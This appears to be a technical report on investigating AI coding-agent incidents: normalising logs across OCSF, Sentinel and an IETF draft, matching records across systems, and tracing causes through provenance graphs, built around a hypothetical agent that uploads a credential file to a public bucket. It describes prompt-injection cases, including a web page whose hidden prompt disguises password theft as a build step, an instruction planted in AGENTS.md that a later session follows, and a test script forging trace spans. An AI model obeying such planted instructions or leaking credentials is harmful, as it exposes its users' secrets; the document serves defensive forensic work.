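OCSF covers security events in general, with classes for logins, process starts, file activity and network connections, so it is a natural choice for four of the five sources in the bug-fix case. Its coverage of agents is newer and thinner. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations. Splunk's *Elevating Security* explains that a profile adds the same set of attributes to several event classes. Tenzir, a security data company, lists only two attributes in its documentation of the AI profile, one for the model and one for the message context. The message context can record whether the participant was a user, assistant, tool, agent, orchestrator or retriever.

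The choice of event class also determines whether the AI attributes are available. The reference page, lmodel's *Slot*, lists the model attribute under three classes: Datastore Activity, Process Activity and API Activity. It does not list the attribute under File Hosting Activity, which might seem the obvious class for an upload. OCSF also already has an object named Agent, which represents a security sensor installed on a machine. A parser that maps the coding agent to that object would wrongly record it as a security sensor.

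*AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the security non-profit OWASP, records agent activity in OCSF's API Activity class and enters the agent as a user of type "AI Agent". It puts the tool's arguments, the stated reasoning, and the step and turn identifiers in a section called `unmapped`. This preserves them, but detection rules written for standard OCSF fields won't check them. Because the agent occupies the user field, the examples also have no place for the person it worked for.

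OWASP's examples are inconsistent, which matters because developers tend to copy examples. One puts the session identifier under `actor` and another under `unmapped`. The operation field holds the general MCP request `tools/call` in one example and the name of the tool, `database_query`, in another, so a count of tool use based on that field would mix the two. The examples also give a database read the activity number that OCSF assigns to "create". A company can still use this mapping, but it should first settle on one place for each value.

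AWS says that the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working to connect the two. An official translation between the two formats would help, since agents mostly produce OpenTelemetry data and security teams increasingly store OCSF. AWS also reported that member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN body, backed OCSF as an international standard, with ratification planned by June 2026. That should encourage vendors to adopt OCSF, but it would not add the missing agent fields.

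#### Microsoft Sentinel

Microsoft's schema distinguishes the participants more clearly than OWASP's mapping. It has separate fields for the agent that acted, the agent it called, the user and the application, so a record of the bug-fix run could name both the coding agent and the developer. However, only seven fields are mandatory, covering the number of events, the start and end times, the product, the vendor, and the schema's name and version. The acting agent's identifier is only recommended and the session is optional, so a record can satisfy the schema and still be useless for finding an agent run.

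Microsoft left the event type open because agents can do so many things. As a result, one parser may write "ToolCall" and another "execute_tool" for the same kind of action, and analysts have to know both. The schema has fields for a tool's identifier, name and type, but not for its arguments. The upload command would have to go into a general field for original request details or into `AdditionalFields`, where analysts can still find it if every parser puts it in the same place. The schema also has a field for "thought process" details, which investigators should treat as a description the model generated, not as the actual cause of its actions.

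#### The IETF draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the strictest format. Each record has twelve mandatory fields, and action types and outcomes come from short fixed lists. The most useful field for an investigator is `record_phase`, which shows whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action. A record from before the upload could prove that a check took place first. The draft also links records cryptographically so that later changes can be detected.

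To protect privacy, the draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the record and stores a cryptographic fingerprint of a tool's parameters, which is a serious drawback for investigations. An investigator who suspects a particular command can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the stored one, but this works only if both sides format the text identically, because one extra space changes the result. Nobody can recover an unknown command from its fingerprint. The draft allows companies to keep the raw text in a separate system, linked by the record identifier, and an investigation would depend on that system.

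The draft is a proposal that the IETF has not adopted as a standard. The current revision dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Borrowing its better ideas, especially `record_phase`, makes more sense than building a company's whole log store on it.

### Mapping the credential upload

Suppose the company bases its common format on OCSF's API Activity class, with extra fields for the agent and its identifiers. The table shows how two invented records of the upload convert to this format. The first is a `tool_result` event from the agent's software, with tool-detail logging turned on. The second is a line from the storage service's access log. Arrows separate native values from normalised ones.

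| Common field | Agent's record | Storage log |
|---|---|---|
| Event class | `tool_result` → API Activity | Access-log line → API Activity |
| Activity | `Bash` → Other (tool execution) | `PUT` → Create |
| Time (UTC) | `2026-10-14T11:32:08.412+02:00` → 09:32:08.412 | `14/Oct/2026:09:32:07 +0000` → 09:32:07, whole seconds |
| Duration | `"2140"` → 2,140 milliseconds | Not recorded |
| Account | `m.ortiz@example.com` → person 1047 | `acct-58213` → person 1047 |
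| Agent | `coding-agent` → agent 12 | Not recorded |
| Session, prompt, sequence | `s-81`, `p-3`, `"47"` → s-81, p-3, 47 | Not recorded |
| Command | Text inside `tool_parameters` → the full upload command | Not recorded |
| Object | No separate field | `project-public/config.yaml` → unchanged |
| Network address | Not recorded | `203.0.113.24` → unchanged |
| Result | `"true"` → Success (command finished without error) | `200` → Success (service stored the object) |
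| Original record | Reference to the stored event | Reference to the stored line |
| Mapping version | agent-map 1.4 | storage-map 2.0 |

The agent's record is more than a second later than the storage log because the agent's software writes its event when the command finishes. Subtracting the duration gives a start time of 09:32:06.272, so the storage service received the file while the command was running. This check works only because the parser converted the duration to a number and both times to UTC. If it had ignored the "+02:00", the two records would appear two hours apart.

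The activity differs between the two records, and the parser should keep that difference. The agent's record shows that a shell tool ran. To call this "create", the parser would have to interpret the command, and shell commands are easy to misread. The company can add that interpretation in a separate field labelled as an inference.

Both accounts resolve to the developer, but only one record names the agent. Filling in "agent 12" for the storage log as well would make a conclusion look like a recorded fact, and a later reader could cite the log as independent proof that the agent made the upload. The field should stay empty until someone has matched the records, and the match should then have its own entry.

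"Success" also means something different in each record. A shell command can finish without error even when its upload failed, for instance if the script ignores errors. Only the storage log shows that the file arrived. The notes in brackets record this difference, which an analyst would miss by counting two successes.

Claude Code's default settings would redact the command field. The normalised record would show that an agent used the shell at about the right time, but the file's name would appear only in the storage log. The investigator could plausibly match the two records but would have no command to confirm the match.

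### How a valid mapping can lose meaning

Suppose the developer clicked to approve the test script, and a rule in the agent's settings automatically approved the upload. Claude Code's `tool_decision` event distinguishes the two. A security team used to firewall logs might convert both to "allowed".

| Tool call | Native decision | Mapping that loses meaning | Mapping that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
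| Test script | Approved by the user | Allowed | Allowed; decided by a person |
| Upload | Approved automatically | Allowed | Allowed; decided by a rule |

If the normalised record shows the decision only as "allowed", an investigator can't tell whether the developer approved the call that caused the leak or a setting allowed it automatically. The developer might be blamed for something the setting allowed, and the company might leave the faulty rule in place. Later processing of the normalised record can't recover who or what approved the call, and validation won't catch the problem because "allowed" is a valid entry. An engineer can test for this fault by converting two records that differ only in who approved the call and checking that the results still differ.

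None of the four formats fully solves this. Neither OpenTelemetry's attributes for model calls and agents nor Microsoft's fields include anything about approval. OCSF has an object for authorisation results that could hold the decision, but OWASP's examples don't use it. Sharif's draft has fields for a person overriding the agent and for the agent referring a decision to a person, but an ordinary click on "approve" doesn't fit neatly into either. A company will probably need to add its own field for who or what decided, along with the rule's name if the source provides it.

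The draft's "success" outcome can also be misread. It means that the system authorised the action if the record was written beforehand, and that the action worked if the record was written afterwards. If a parser drops `record_phase` and converts every "success" to "completed", an upload that the system authorised but the network then blocked would appear as a completed leak.

### Converting at collection or at search

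A company can convert each record once, when it arrives, or store the native record and convert it whenever someone searches. Elastic's pipeline converts records on arrival. In Sentinel, an analyst queries `_Im_AgentEvent` as if it were a table, and the Agent Event parsers convert each source's records into the common fields at search time.

Converting events on arrival reduces the computation needed for repeated searches, because each event is converted only once. With conversion at search time, a detection rule that runs every five minutes and looks back over the past hour converts each event 12 times, and 50 such rules convert it 600 times. Microsoft's parsers reduce this work by letting analysts filter by time, agent or user, but a rule that looks at every agent gains little from the agent and user filters.

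AWS claims larger benefits for a shared format, including connecting new log sources in hours instead of weeks and lower storage and search costs. It gives no measurements, and it helped found OCSF and sells services that use it. Some benefit is plausible, since analysts who know one set of fields don't need to learn a new one for each product.

Mistakes are easier to correct when the team translates events at search time. If it discovers the "allowed" fault after 90 days, it can repair the parser, and the next search will show the right values for the whole period. A company that converted a million events a day on arrival would have to convert 90 million records again, and could do so only if it had kept the originals. But with search-time translation, the same search can return different results before and after the repair, so the team may be unable to reproduce a finding unless it recorded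 which parser version produced it.

Changing field names cause trouble with both methods. Fngi warns that a dashboard tied to one name can silently miss data after a software update. It recommends normalising names as the data leaves the source system, treating them as a versioned contract, and regularly checking how much of the data a dashboard covers. A search-time parser has to recognise every name in the stored history, whereas a parser that runs on arrival needs only the names in current use, but someone must update it before the new software goes live.

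Some software writes events directly in the common format. In March 2026 the developer johntmyers submitted code that lets a sandbox record its activity as OCSF events, with 93 tests of the event classes and formats. This removes a conversion step and the mistakes that come with it, but there is then no richer native record to check if the developer left something out. The code also follows OCSF 1.7.0, the version before the AI profile, so its events will lack that profile's attributes until someone updates the code.

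For most companies, it is safest to store every native record unchanged and convert a small set of fields on arrival: time, account, agent, session, tool, result and who approved the action. Detection rules can then run quickly on fields whose meaning rarely changes. Prompts, tool arguments and provider-specific details can stay in native form until an investigator needs them. This requires extra storage, and the company has to maintain two kinds of parser. A small team with few agents that searches its records only after an incident could reasonably convert everything at search time, as long as it keeps old versions of its parsers.

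## How are records of the same action matched across systems?

The normalised storage record of the upload names the developer's account but leaves the agent field empty. To fill it, an investigator has to find the agent's record of the upload and show that both records describe the same event. The best evidence is an identifier that appears in both. Without one, the investigator has to rely on which process started which, identical content and timing, any of which can lead to the wrong event.

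### Matching by shared identifier

Claude Code gives each tool call a `tool_use_id`, in addition to its session and prompt identifiers. The approval event and the result event both include this ID, so an investigator can match a call's result to its approval without comparing timestamps. Anthropic documents similar links between these events and the transcript that Claude Code saves, but warns that the transcript format changes between versions, so any update can break software that relies on those links.

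These identifiers mostly stay inside the agent's own records. A trace identifier can travel to other systems, in a short text value named `traceparent` that follows a web standard, W3C Trace Context. The value contains the identifiers of the trace and of the current span. With tracing on, the request for ticket 4127 would carry it like this:

1. Claude Code opens a span for the tool call.
2. It adds `traceparent` to the request it sends to the tool server.
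3. The server reads the value and opens its own span with the same trace identifier and the agent's span as parent.
4. If the server calls another service, it passes the trace identifier on, with its own span as the new parent.

A search for the trace identifier then finds the agent's call, the server's work and any further calls. Claude Code passes the same value to shell commands in an environment variable, a named setting that a program inherits from the program that started it.

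Both sides have to look for the value under the same name. In a proposal for a related agent protocol, Cole gives the example of one program writing `traceparent` where another expects `otel.traceparent`. The July 2026 version of MCP standardised the name. According to the project's preview of that version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a trace can now follow a tool call from the agent's application through the server to whatever the server calls.

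### Where identifiers get lost

A fixed name doesn't help if one side doesn't send the value or the other doesn't read it. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software, notes that an MCP client and server produce separate traces by default. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes passing trace context as an advanced feature that most users don't need. Engineers watching one program may not need it, but an investigator needs the link between programs. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has to patch the internals of version 1 of the MCP Python library to read the value on the server side, while version 2 passes it on without a patch.

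By default, Claude Code sends `traceparent` only when it is set to connect directly to Anthropic's model service, because some intermediary servers reject unfamiliar headers. The same condition applies to HTTP requests to tool servers and to the variable for shell commands. A company that routes model traffic through its own gateway therefore also loses the trace link to its tool servers unless it changes a setting.

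The upload in the bug-fix case would probably lose the identifier even with the right settings. The upload program inherits the variable but ignores it unless its developers added tracing support, and the storage log has no field for the identifier.

Session identifiers have also become less useful. Under earlier versions of MCP, a server could issue a session identifier that the client had to repeat on every request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of that identifier, a change that lets any copy of a server answer any request. OpenTelemetry still defines a field for the identifier, but the field will be empty for servers on the new version. A server that needs to remember something between calls can issue its own handle, such as a shopping-basket number, which the model passes back as a tool argument. Investigators can use these handles to match records only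 if the company logs tool arguments.

The new version can also give one action several request numbers. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must resend the request under a new number, though the server may already have carried out the first. If a tool needs the user's confirmation, the server returns a question and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. An analyst counting requests could mistake one confirmed deletion for two.

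Even a matching identifier proves only that two records refer to the same request. The software described in *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) can label a link between events as an exact identity match without labelling it as causal. Any program the agent starts can read the `traceparent` variable, so a malicious test script could send false spans under the real trace.

### Recording who asked whom

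A shared account hides both the person who made a request and the agent that carried it out. Suppose the company moves its coding agents to a server where every run uses the account `svc-agents`, and the bug-fix agent hands testing to a sub-agent. Each record then needs separate fields for the account, the person who made the request, the agent that acted and the call that started that agent.

| Event | Account | Requested by | Acting agent | Span | Parent span |
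|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent calls the sub-agent | `svc-agents` | Person 1047 | Agent 12 | b7 | a1, the developer's request |
| Sub-agent runs the test script | `svc-agents` | Person 1047 | Sub-agent 12-b | c3 | b7 |
| Storage service receives the file | `svc-agents` | Not recorded | Not recorded | None | None |

An investigator can follow the parent spans from the test script to the sub-agent's call and then to the developer's request. When tracing is on, Claude Code nests a sub-agent's spans under the call that started it, but it does not add the user's identity. According to Anthropic, the identity fields describe the credential the agent uses to call the company's models, so a service with thousands of users would show the same identity for all of them. The application has to attach the user's identifier each time it starts the agent, and should take it from its own login system,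 since anyone can type another person's name into a prompt.

Kubernetes' *0033 Observability*, a proposal for networks of agents, uses W3C Baggage to pass the identifier of the user who delegated authority. Baggage accompanies `traceparent` and carries extra values from one service to the next. An internal number is a safer identifier than an email address because the value can reach outside services.

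The storage service's records still can't be matched directly to a single run, because the runs share an account. An investigator could tell the runs apart if the identity provider issued a separate token for each one and the storage log kept the token's identifier. Otherwise, the investigator has to use indirect evidence to match the last row of the table.

### Process ancestry and content

Operating systems record which process started each new one, so an investigator can trace an upload program back to the shell that launched it, and from there to the coding agent. The visible link between a task and the agent can be lost when an intermediate process starts the task and exits at once, as *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes. Operating systems also reuse process numbers, so a record needs the machine and the process's start time as well as its number.

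Cui and colleagues' software passes labels between processes and files inside the Linux kernel, much as Bao and colleagues' does. In a controlled test, it recovered a chain between processes that the application's trace had missed. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2 to 3.5 per cent. The researchers deliberately made it link too much, so when a labelled child process exits, the software marks the parent as influenced even if no data passed between them. A label is therefore a reason to examine a process, but it doesn't prove that the process received anything.

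Records that can't be linked by ancestry can be linked by content. If `config.yaml` on the laptop has the same cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, as the stored object, the two are almost certainly identical. The match doesn't show who uploaded the file, since every developer on the project may have a copy. Any change of format breaks the match, as it does with the IETF draft's fingerprints, and Wong and Chen's software may rearrange structured data before storing it. The hash of a full web page also won't match the hash of a shortened copy in the agent's log.

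Records can also be matched by network connections and file identifiers. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes an investigation tool in which a language model suggests missing steps in an attack, and a separate program checks each suggestion against surviving records. The program looks for shared identifiers, such as a connection's addresses and ports, a file's number on disk or a chain of parent processes. Separating these tasks is sensible for any matching software that uses a model, because a plausible suggestion isn't evidence that two records belong together.

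### The arithmetic of time windows

When nothing else links two records, analysts often look for events that happened at about the same time. Suppose the storage service receives 50 similar uploads a second, and the analyst accepts anything within two seconds either side of the agent's record. The window is four seconds long, so it contains about

50 × (2 + 2) = 200 candidates.

If nothing else separates the candidate events, a random choice has about a 1 in 200 chance of being right. Choosing the nearest in time may do little better, because small clock errors can change which event is nearest. Narrowing the time window to 10 milliseconds either side would leave one candidate on average, but a window that narrow is useless with a log that records only whole seconds.

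Filtering by other fields works better. If one upload in 100 uses the developer's account, filtering by account leaves two candidates. The reductions from several filters multiply only if the filters are independent. If the developer's account is nearly always used from the office, adding the office's network address as a filter removes few further candidates.

Even when an event is rare, an unrelated one like it can fall inside the matching window. If similar uploads under the account arrive at random, at an average of three a minute, the four-second window contains 0.2 unrelated uploads on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. A single candidate is therefore much stronger evidence of a match when the account usually has few such uploads.

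### Clocks, late records and order

A narrow time window misses the true match if the clocks disagree. Investigators can estimate the difference from a request that both machines logged. Suppose the laptop sends a request at 09:30:40.100 and receives the reply at 09:30:40.500, while the tool server logs the request's arrival at 09:30:43.250. The request must have arrived between the two laptop times, so the server's clock is between 2.75 and 3.15 seconds ahead. Investigators should store this correction separately and leave the original time unchanged.

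The upload records can match even if the two systems' clocks differ slightly. The command ran from 09:32:06.272 to 09:32:08.412, and the storage log gives the time only to the second, as 09:32:07. These times are consistent if the storage service's clock is up to about 1.4 seconds slow or 1.7 seconds fast relative to the laptop's.

Records can also arrive long after the events they describe. By default, Claude Code sends traces and events every five seconds, so a program that matches records as they arrive and waits only two seconds will miss many of them. Each normalised record should have both an event time and an arrival time, and the matching program should run again for late records. Some records never arrive. If someone kills the agent's process, unsent records are lost. When the agent runs inside another application and the collector is unreachable, Claude Code by default drops the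 records without reporting an error to that application, and the agent keeps working.

Sequence numbers avoid some clock problems but have limits of their own. Claude Code's `event.sequence` starts at zero with each new process, and a session can continue in a later process, so the numbers can repeat or go backwards within one session. Anthropic recommends sorting by timestamp and using the sequence number only to order events with equal timestamps. Within a single process, a gap in the numbers can indicate a lost record.

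Even perfect clocks give only the time order of events. Causal order is stricter. One event comes before another in causal order if the same process did both in that sequence, if the first was the sending of a message and the second was its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. In the bug-fix case, the tool server returned the web page, the agent put the page's text in a prompt, and the model's reply to that prompt requested the upload, so the page could have influenced the upload. If another developer saved a file a second before the upload and nothing from that file reached the agent, the save came earlier in time but does not precede the upload in causal order. A causal chain shows that influence was possible, but investigators need further evidence to establish whether it occurred.

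### How AgentSight joins model traffic to system events

AgentSight, software built by Zheng and colleagues, combines several kinds of indirect match. It needs no changes to the agent and uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel.

First, it attaches to the functions that the agent uses to encrypt and decrypt network traffic, so it can read model requests before encryption and replies after decryption. It reassembles replies that arrive in pieces. It also watches the kernel for new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel tracks which processes the agent and its descendants start, and it discards events from all others.

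A second program then links the two streams. It looks for system events in the 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model reply, checks the process family tree, and searches the events for file names, web addresses or commands from the reply. At 50 similar events a second, half a second would contain 25 candidates, so the program has to rely mainly on the family tree and the matching text. A separate language model then reads the joined trace as a security analyst would and gives an explanation and a confidence score.

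Zheng and colleagues demonstrated AgentSight on three cases. In the password-file attack, a project's README sent the agent to a web page whose hidden prompt disguised the theft as a build step. AgentSight connected the page to the outgoing file, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. The model also identified the tool error that made the research agent keep repeating a failed search. Judging by the trace, clearer roles could save time for the six coding agents that blocked each other's files. These cases show that the method can work, but the researchers did not count wrong or missed links, so its accuracy is unknown.

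There is better evidence on how much AgentSight slows an agent down. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code three times on each of three tasks, with and without AgentSight. Bao and colleagues later repeated the comparison on similar tasks with a newer version of Claude Code and five runs each.

| Task | Without AgentSight (Zheng) | With AgentSight (Zheng) | Slowdown (Zheng) | Slowdown (Bao) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
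| Understanding a code project | 128.0 s | 132.3 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.5 s | 23.6 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a project | 92.4 s | 92.7 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The slowdown averages 2.9 per cent in both studies. The figures for single tasks are less reliable because there were few runs and model response times vary a lot.

AgentSight can't capture work that runs outside the agent's process tree, such as the scheduled job in Bao and colleagues' staged attack. In their second test, one agent session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it. By Bao and colleagues' account, AgentSight could record both sessions but not link them. Their own software linked them using file labels, with a slowdown of 4.5 to 8 per cent. They inferred AgentSight's failure from its design and did not run it on these attacks.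 The inference looks sound for the scheduled job, since AgentSight's filter excludes the scheduler by definition.

AgentSight also needs elevated permissions and runs only on Linux, so it would not cover a developer's Mac. Some agents, including Claude Code, include encryption code in their own program instead of using the system's copy. According to its documentation, AgentSight finds that code automatically when it launches the agent, but needs the program's location to attach to a Claude process that is already running. The text matching can also fail if the model writes a script that assembles an address from parts, because the full address never appears in the reply.

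### ExecWeave's rule for leaving records unmatched

Wong and Chen's ExecWeave is more cautious about linking a command in the agent's log to a process on the machine. They argue that a false link can be worse than an admitted gap, since it may lead investigators to blame one agent for what another did.

For each command, ExecWeave searches for process starts from the moment the agent's log reports the command. The search ends after three seconds, or earlier if the tool call finishes or the agent issues another command. A process is a candidate if its program name or arguments fit the command. If there is exactly one candidate, ExecWeave creates a link and labels it as inferred and non-causal. If there are none or several, it creates no link. Each link also has a score between 0.80 and 0.95, but ExecWeave never uses the score to choose between candidates. It grades inferred links D as evidence,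 below anything observed directly.

In synthetic tests with several matching processes, ExecWeave left the command unmatched as intended, while a version that chose the nearest process made false links. But when the researchers removed the true process from the records and left one similar process, ExecWeave could link the command to that process instead. A simpler rule based only on the program's path did equally well, so these tests give no reason to prefer the full method.

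ExecWeave's portable collector takes snapshots of running processes at intervals, so it often misses short-lived ones. When child processes lasted about 16 milliseconds, it caught 18 of 30 with snapshots every 20 milliseconds and none of 30 with snapshots every half-second. It caught all 30 that lasted just over half a second. The two-second upload would therefore almost certainly appear, but a quick command that copied the password beforehand might not. Because the collector can miss processes, the only matching process it recorded may not be the right one.

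The portable collector is also slow. It increased running time by a median of 409 per cent on a task that normally took 0.09 seconds, 85 per cent on one of 1.3 seconds and 62 per cent on one of 4.1 seconds. These tasks only handled files and started processes, whereas AgentSight's included long waits for a model, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Wong and Chen also ran one real group of agents with a model on the same machine, and ExecWeave connected all three agents to their process. That confirms the parts work together but is little evidence of accuracy elsewhere.

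ExecWeave can't record what happens inside a remote tool server or a hosted model. In the bug-fix case, it could show that the laptop contacted the tool server, but investigators would need the server's own log to find out what the server did next. Its portable collector records that a file changed, but not which process changed it. A separate Linux mode records file and network activity by process, but only for processes it follows from the start.

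### Microsoft's investigation sequence

Matching records is easier once the investigator has narrowed the search. Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for investigating its Copilot and Azure AI services sets out the steps in order.

- Scope: who used the system, when, and which services were involved.
- Context: what the system accessed, what data it may have exposed, and whether this fits expected behaviour.
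- Signal: what the alerts mean in light of that activity, such as a warning about a hidden instruction or an exposed credential.

An investigator often learns of an incident from an alert before being able to judge what the alert means. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that Microsoft's playbook treats a positive jailbreak flag as a possible attack that still needs confirmation. More than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour are also only a reason to check, because a busy employee or an automated process could produce them.

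The playbook connects alerts about stolen credentials to other actions, such as listing access keys, within one hour. This window is so wide that if staff list keys once a minute, every alert has about 60 candidate matches. The method therefore works only where such actions are rare or the investigator has already narrowed down the accounts.

Shared accounts also cause the most problems at the scope step. According to TechInformed, the playbook includes a search for agents that people can use without signing in, because those agents' activity is harder to tie to a person. Microsoft's audit logs also omit the full text of prompts and replies, which investigators have to get from a separate product.

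For the leaked password, the scope is person 1047, the laptop, the tool server, the identity provider and the storage service on the morning of 14 October. The context is a configuration file containing a password in a public bucket. The signal would be an alert about the exposed password, and the joined records show which run the alert belongs to.

### The bug fix as one timeline

The timeline below uses the original case, in which the agent runs on the developer's laptop. It assumes that tracing and tool details were turned on, that the tool server read `traceparent`, and that the investigator has corrected the clocks. A match is certain if the records share a unique identifier or an unbroken chain of parent processes, because it could then be wrong only if a record were false. A match is probable if several indirect facts agree but another explanation remains possible.

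| Time (UTC) | Source | Event | Link to the agent run | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30:12 | Agent's software | Developer asks for a fix to ticket 4127 | Starts prompt p-3 in session s-81 | Certain |
| 09:30:15 | Tool server | Returns the ticket | Same trace identifier as the agent's call | Certain |
| 09:30:43 | Tool server | Returns the web page | Same trace identifier as the agent's call | Certain |
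| 09:31:20 | Operating system | Test script starts | Parent processes lead to the agent, which ran only session s-81 | Certain |
| 09:32:04 | Identity provider | Issues a storage token to person 1047 | Same account and network address; the agent was running a command to request a token | Probable |
| 09:32:06.2 | Agent's software | A rule approves the upload | Same tool-call identifier as the upload's result | Certain |
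| 09:32:06.3 | Operating system | Upload program starts, opens `config.yaml` and connects to the storage service | Parent processes lead to the agent | Certain |
| 09:32:07 | Storage service | Stores `config.yaml` | Same account, address, file name and content hash; time falls within the upload command | Probable |
| 09:34:51 | Agent's software | Reports that the bug is fixed | Same session and prompt | Certain |

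The token match is the weaker of the two probable matches because the developer's editor may request tokens from the same laptop under the same account, and the identity provider's log doesn't record which program requested a token.

The storage match has much better support. The log contains only one write to that file that morning, and the operating system recorded the agent's upload program connecting to the service at the right moment. No single record rules out the very unlikely possibility that the agent's upload failed and someone else with access to the account uploaded an identical copy from the same office within the same two seconds. If the storage log had kept the connection's port number as well as its address, the investigator could match the port number to the laptop's record of the connection and treat the match as certain, unless a shared office router had changed the number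 on the way.

The entry for each match should list the two original records, the method, the time window, any clock correction and the grade. A later reader can then reject the token match without rebuilding the rest of the timeline. The grade covers only whether the records belong to the same run. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses a separate scale for where an action came from: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent took it on its own initiative, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. An investigator can be certain that the agent started the upload program and still not have enough evidence to say why.

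## How can investigators tell what led an agent to act?

The timeline of the bug fix shows that the agent read the ticket, opened the web page and ran the test script before it uploaded the configuration file. Any of those steps could have prompted the upload, as could the developer's request or a file the agent read earlier in the session. Investigators can use the order of events to rule out anything that happened after the upload, but not to tell which earlier event prompted it.

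Picking the nearest earlier step doesn't work well either, because agents often go back to something they read many steps earlier, and two calls in a row may be unrelated. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) tested this method on template-generated travel conversations, where the true links between tool calls were known because each correct plan was a program. Linking neighbouring calls scored 0.711 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of reported links that are right with the share of true links found.

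### Tracing backwards and forwards

A provenance graph replaces the line of events with a network in which edges link actions and pieces of data. Investigators have used such graphs on break-ins since at least 2003, when two researchers at the University of Michigan built a tool called BackTracker. It logged processes, files and the system calls that connected them. The investigator gave it a starting point, such as a system file that someone had altered, and it worked backwards:

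1. Put the suspicious item in the graph, with a cutoff time by which it was already bad.
2. Read the log from the newest event to the oldest.
3. When an event affected an item in the graph before that item's cutoff, add the event's source to the graph. The event's time becomes the source's own cutoff.
4. Carry on to the start of the log.

The cutoffs exclude events that happened too late to be causes. A program that read a file at 09:31 can't have read a change made at 09:33. For the leaked password, the trace runs from the stored file to the upload program, and from there to `config.yaml`, the storage token and the agent. It then continues to everything the agent had read before it issued the upload command, but excludes anything the agent read later.

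Forward tracing starts from a source and finds everything it may have affected. Later work at Michigan, *Analyzing Intrusions Using Operating System*, covers both forward and backward tracing. A forward trace from the web page reaches the test script and the upload. It also reaches the bug fix, because the agent finished the fix after reading the page. The security team should therefore review the new code too, which it might not think to do if it only traced back from the leak.

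BackTracker's graph contained only operating-system objects. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard, gives a more general vocabulary with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a document. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, in Dublin Core's summary, bears responsibility for an activity or an entity's existence. The web page is an entity and the browsing call is an activity. The developer is an "agent" in this sense, so a team that loads AI agent logs into a PROV database should check whether each "agent" field uses PROV's meaning or refers to an AI agent.

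### Dependency explosion

Suppose a program reads 100 files and then writes 100 files. The operating system records the reads and writes but not which input went into which output, so each output may depend on all 100 inputs. The graph needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 edges, even if each output came from a single input and only 100 of the edges are correct. This problem, called dependency explosion, spreads to any program that later reads one of the outputs, because that program inherits all 100 inputs as possible causes.

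In one real break-in from BackTracker's first tests, 24 hours of logs held 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from an altered login program cut this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, still too many to read. Much of the excess came from a few shared files. For example, the command shell reads its history file when it starts and writes to it when it exits, so each shell appeared to depend on every earlier one. After the researchers filtered out such files, along with files that nobody had changed and minor helper programs, 24 objects and 28 events remained. However, investigators could miss part of an attack if it runs through a file on the ignore list.

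Agents make the problem worse because a model takes in its whole context at once. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), on erasing material from a model's memory, treats each reply as influenced by every message in the context and draws an edge from each message to the reply. After 100 inputs, the next action has 100 possible causes. An investigator can often read an ordinary program's code to see which input affects which output, but reading a prompt doesn't show this, because the page's hidden instructions and the developer's request are both text that the model may or may not follow.

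The number of edges also grows quickly over a run. If each of n steps may depend on every earlier step, the graph has n(n − 1)/2 edges, which is 4,950 for 100 steps and 19,900 for 200. This graph shows only the number and order of the steps. When the agent compacts its history, the graph has fewer edges, but the summary depends on everything it replaced, so a backward trace through it still reaches every earlier step.

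A company can avoid some of this by giving the model less context. The system in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* starts a new model session for every query and chooses which earlier messages to include. In the paper's example, the eighth message depends on only two of the previous seven. Investigators can rule out a direct effect from the other five because the model never received them, though they may have shaped the two it did receive. The company has to set this up before the incident, and an agent that gets too little context may do its job badly.

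### What influenced an action and what supports a claim

A graph with only one kind of edge can't show that the web page may have influenced the upload but didn't justify it. In their survey of 71 works on tracing agents, Wang and colleagues define nine relations. Three (use, generate and derive) keep their PROV meaning, four are stricter versions of PROV relations, and two (support and contradict) are new, because PROV doesn't compare the contents of two documents. The examples below come from the bug fix, with some invented details.

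| Relation | Example | How an investigator establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The model call that led to the upload received the web page | Log |
| Generate | The browsing call returned the page's text | Log |
| Derive | The upload command copied a phrase from the page | Comparing the texts |
| Trigger | Without the page, the agent would not have uploaded anything | Rerunning the step without the page; sometimes a log |
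| Depend on | With a different page, the agent would have uploaded to a different bucket | Rerunning the step with the page changed |
| Support | A passing test backs the agent's report that it fixed the bug | Judgement |
| Contradict | A second log of the same test shows a failure | Judgement |
| Invalidate | After a reliable later test fails, nobody should rely on the report, though the record stays | Judgement |
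| Update | A new `config.yaml` replaces the old one at the same path | Log, if the system keeps versions |

For the leak, the investigator mostly needs the first five. "Use" is the easiest to prove, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. A model call may use ten documents and depend on only one, so a log showing that the page was in the prompt proves only that the page could have mattered. "Trigger" and "depend on" are claims about what would have happened otherwise, which an investigator usually can't establish from a log of what did happen. The exception is a step that ordinary software starts automatically, such as a retry after an error.

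Investigators need to establish both what caused the upload and whether anything justified it before the company can decide whether to blame the developer, the agent's settings or the page's author. A company policy that allowed such uploads would justify the action even if the agent had never read it, and a false note in the agent's memory can trigger an action without justifying it.

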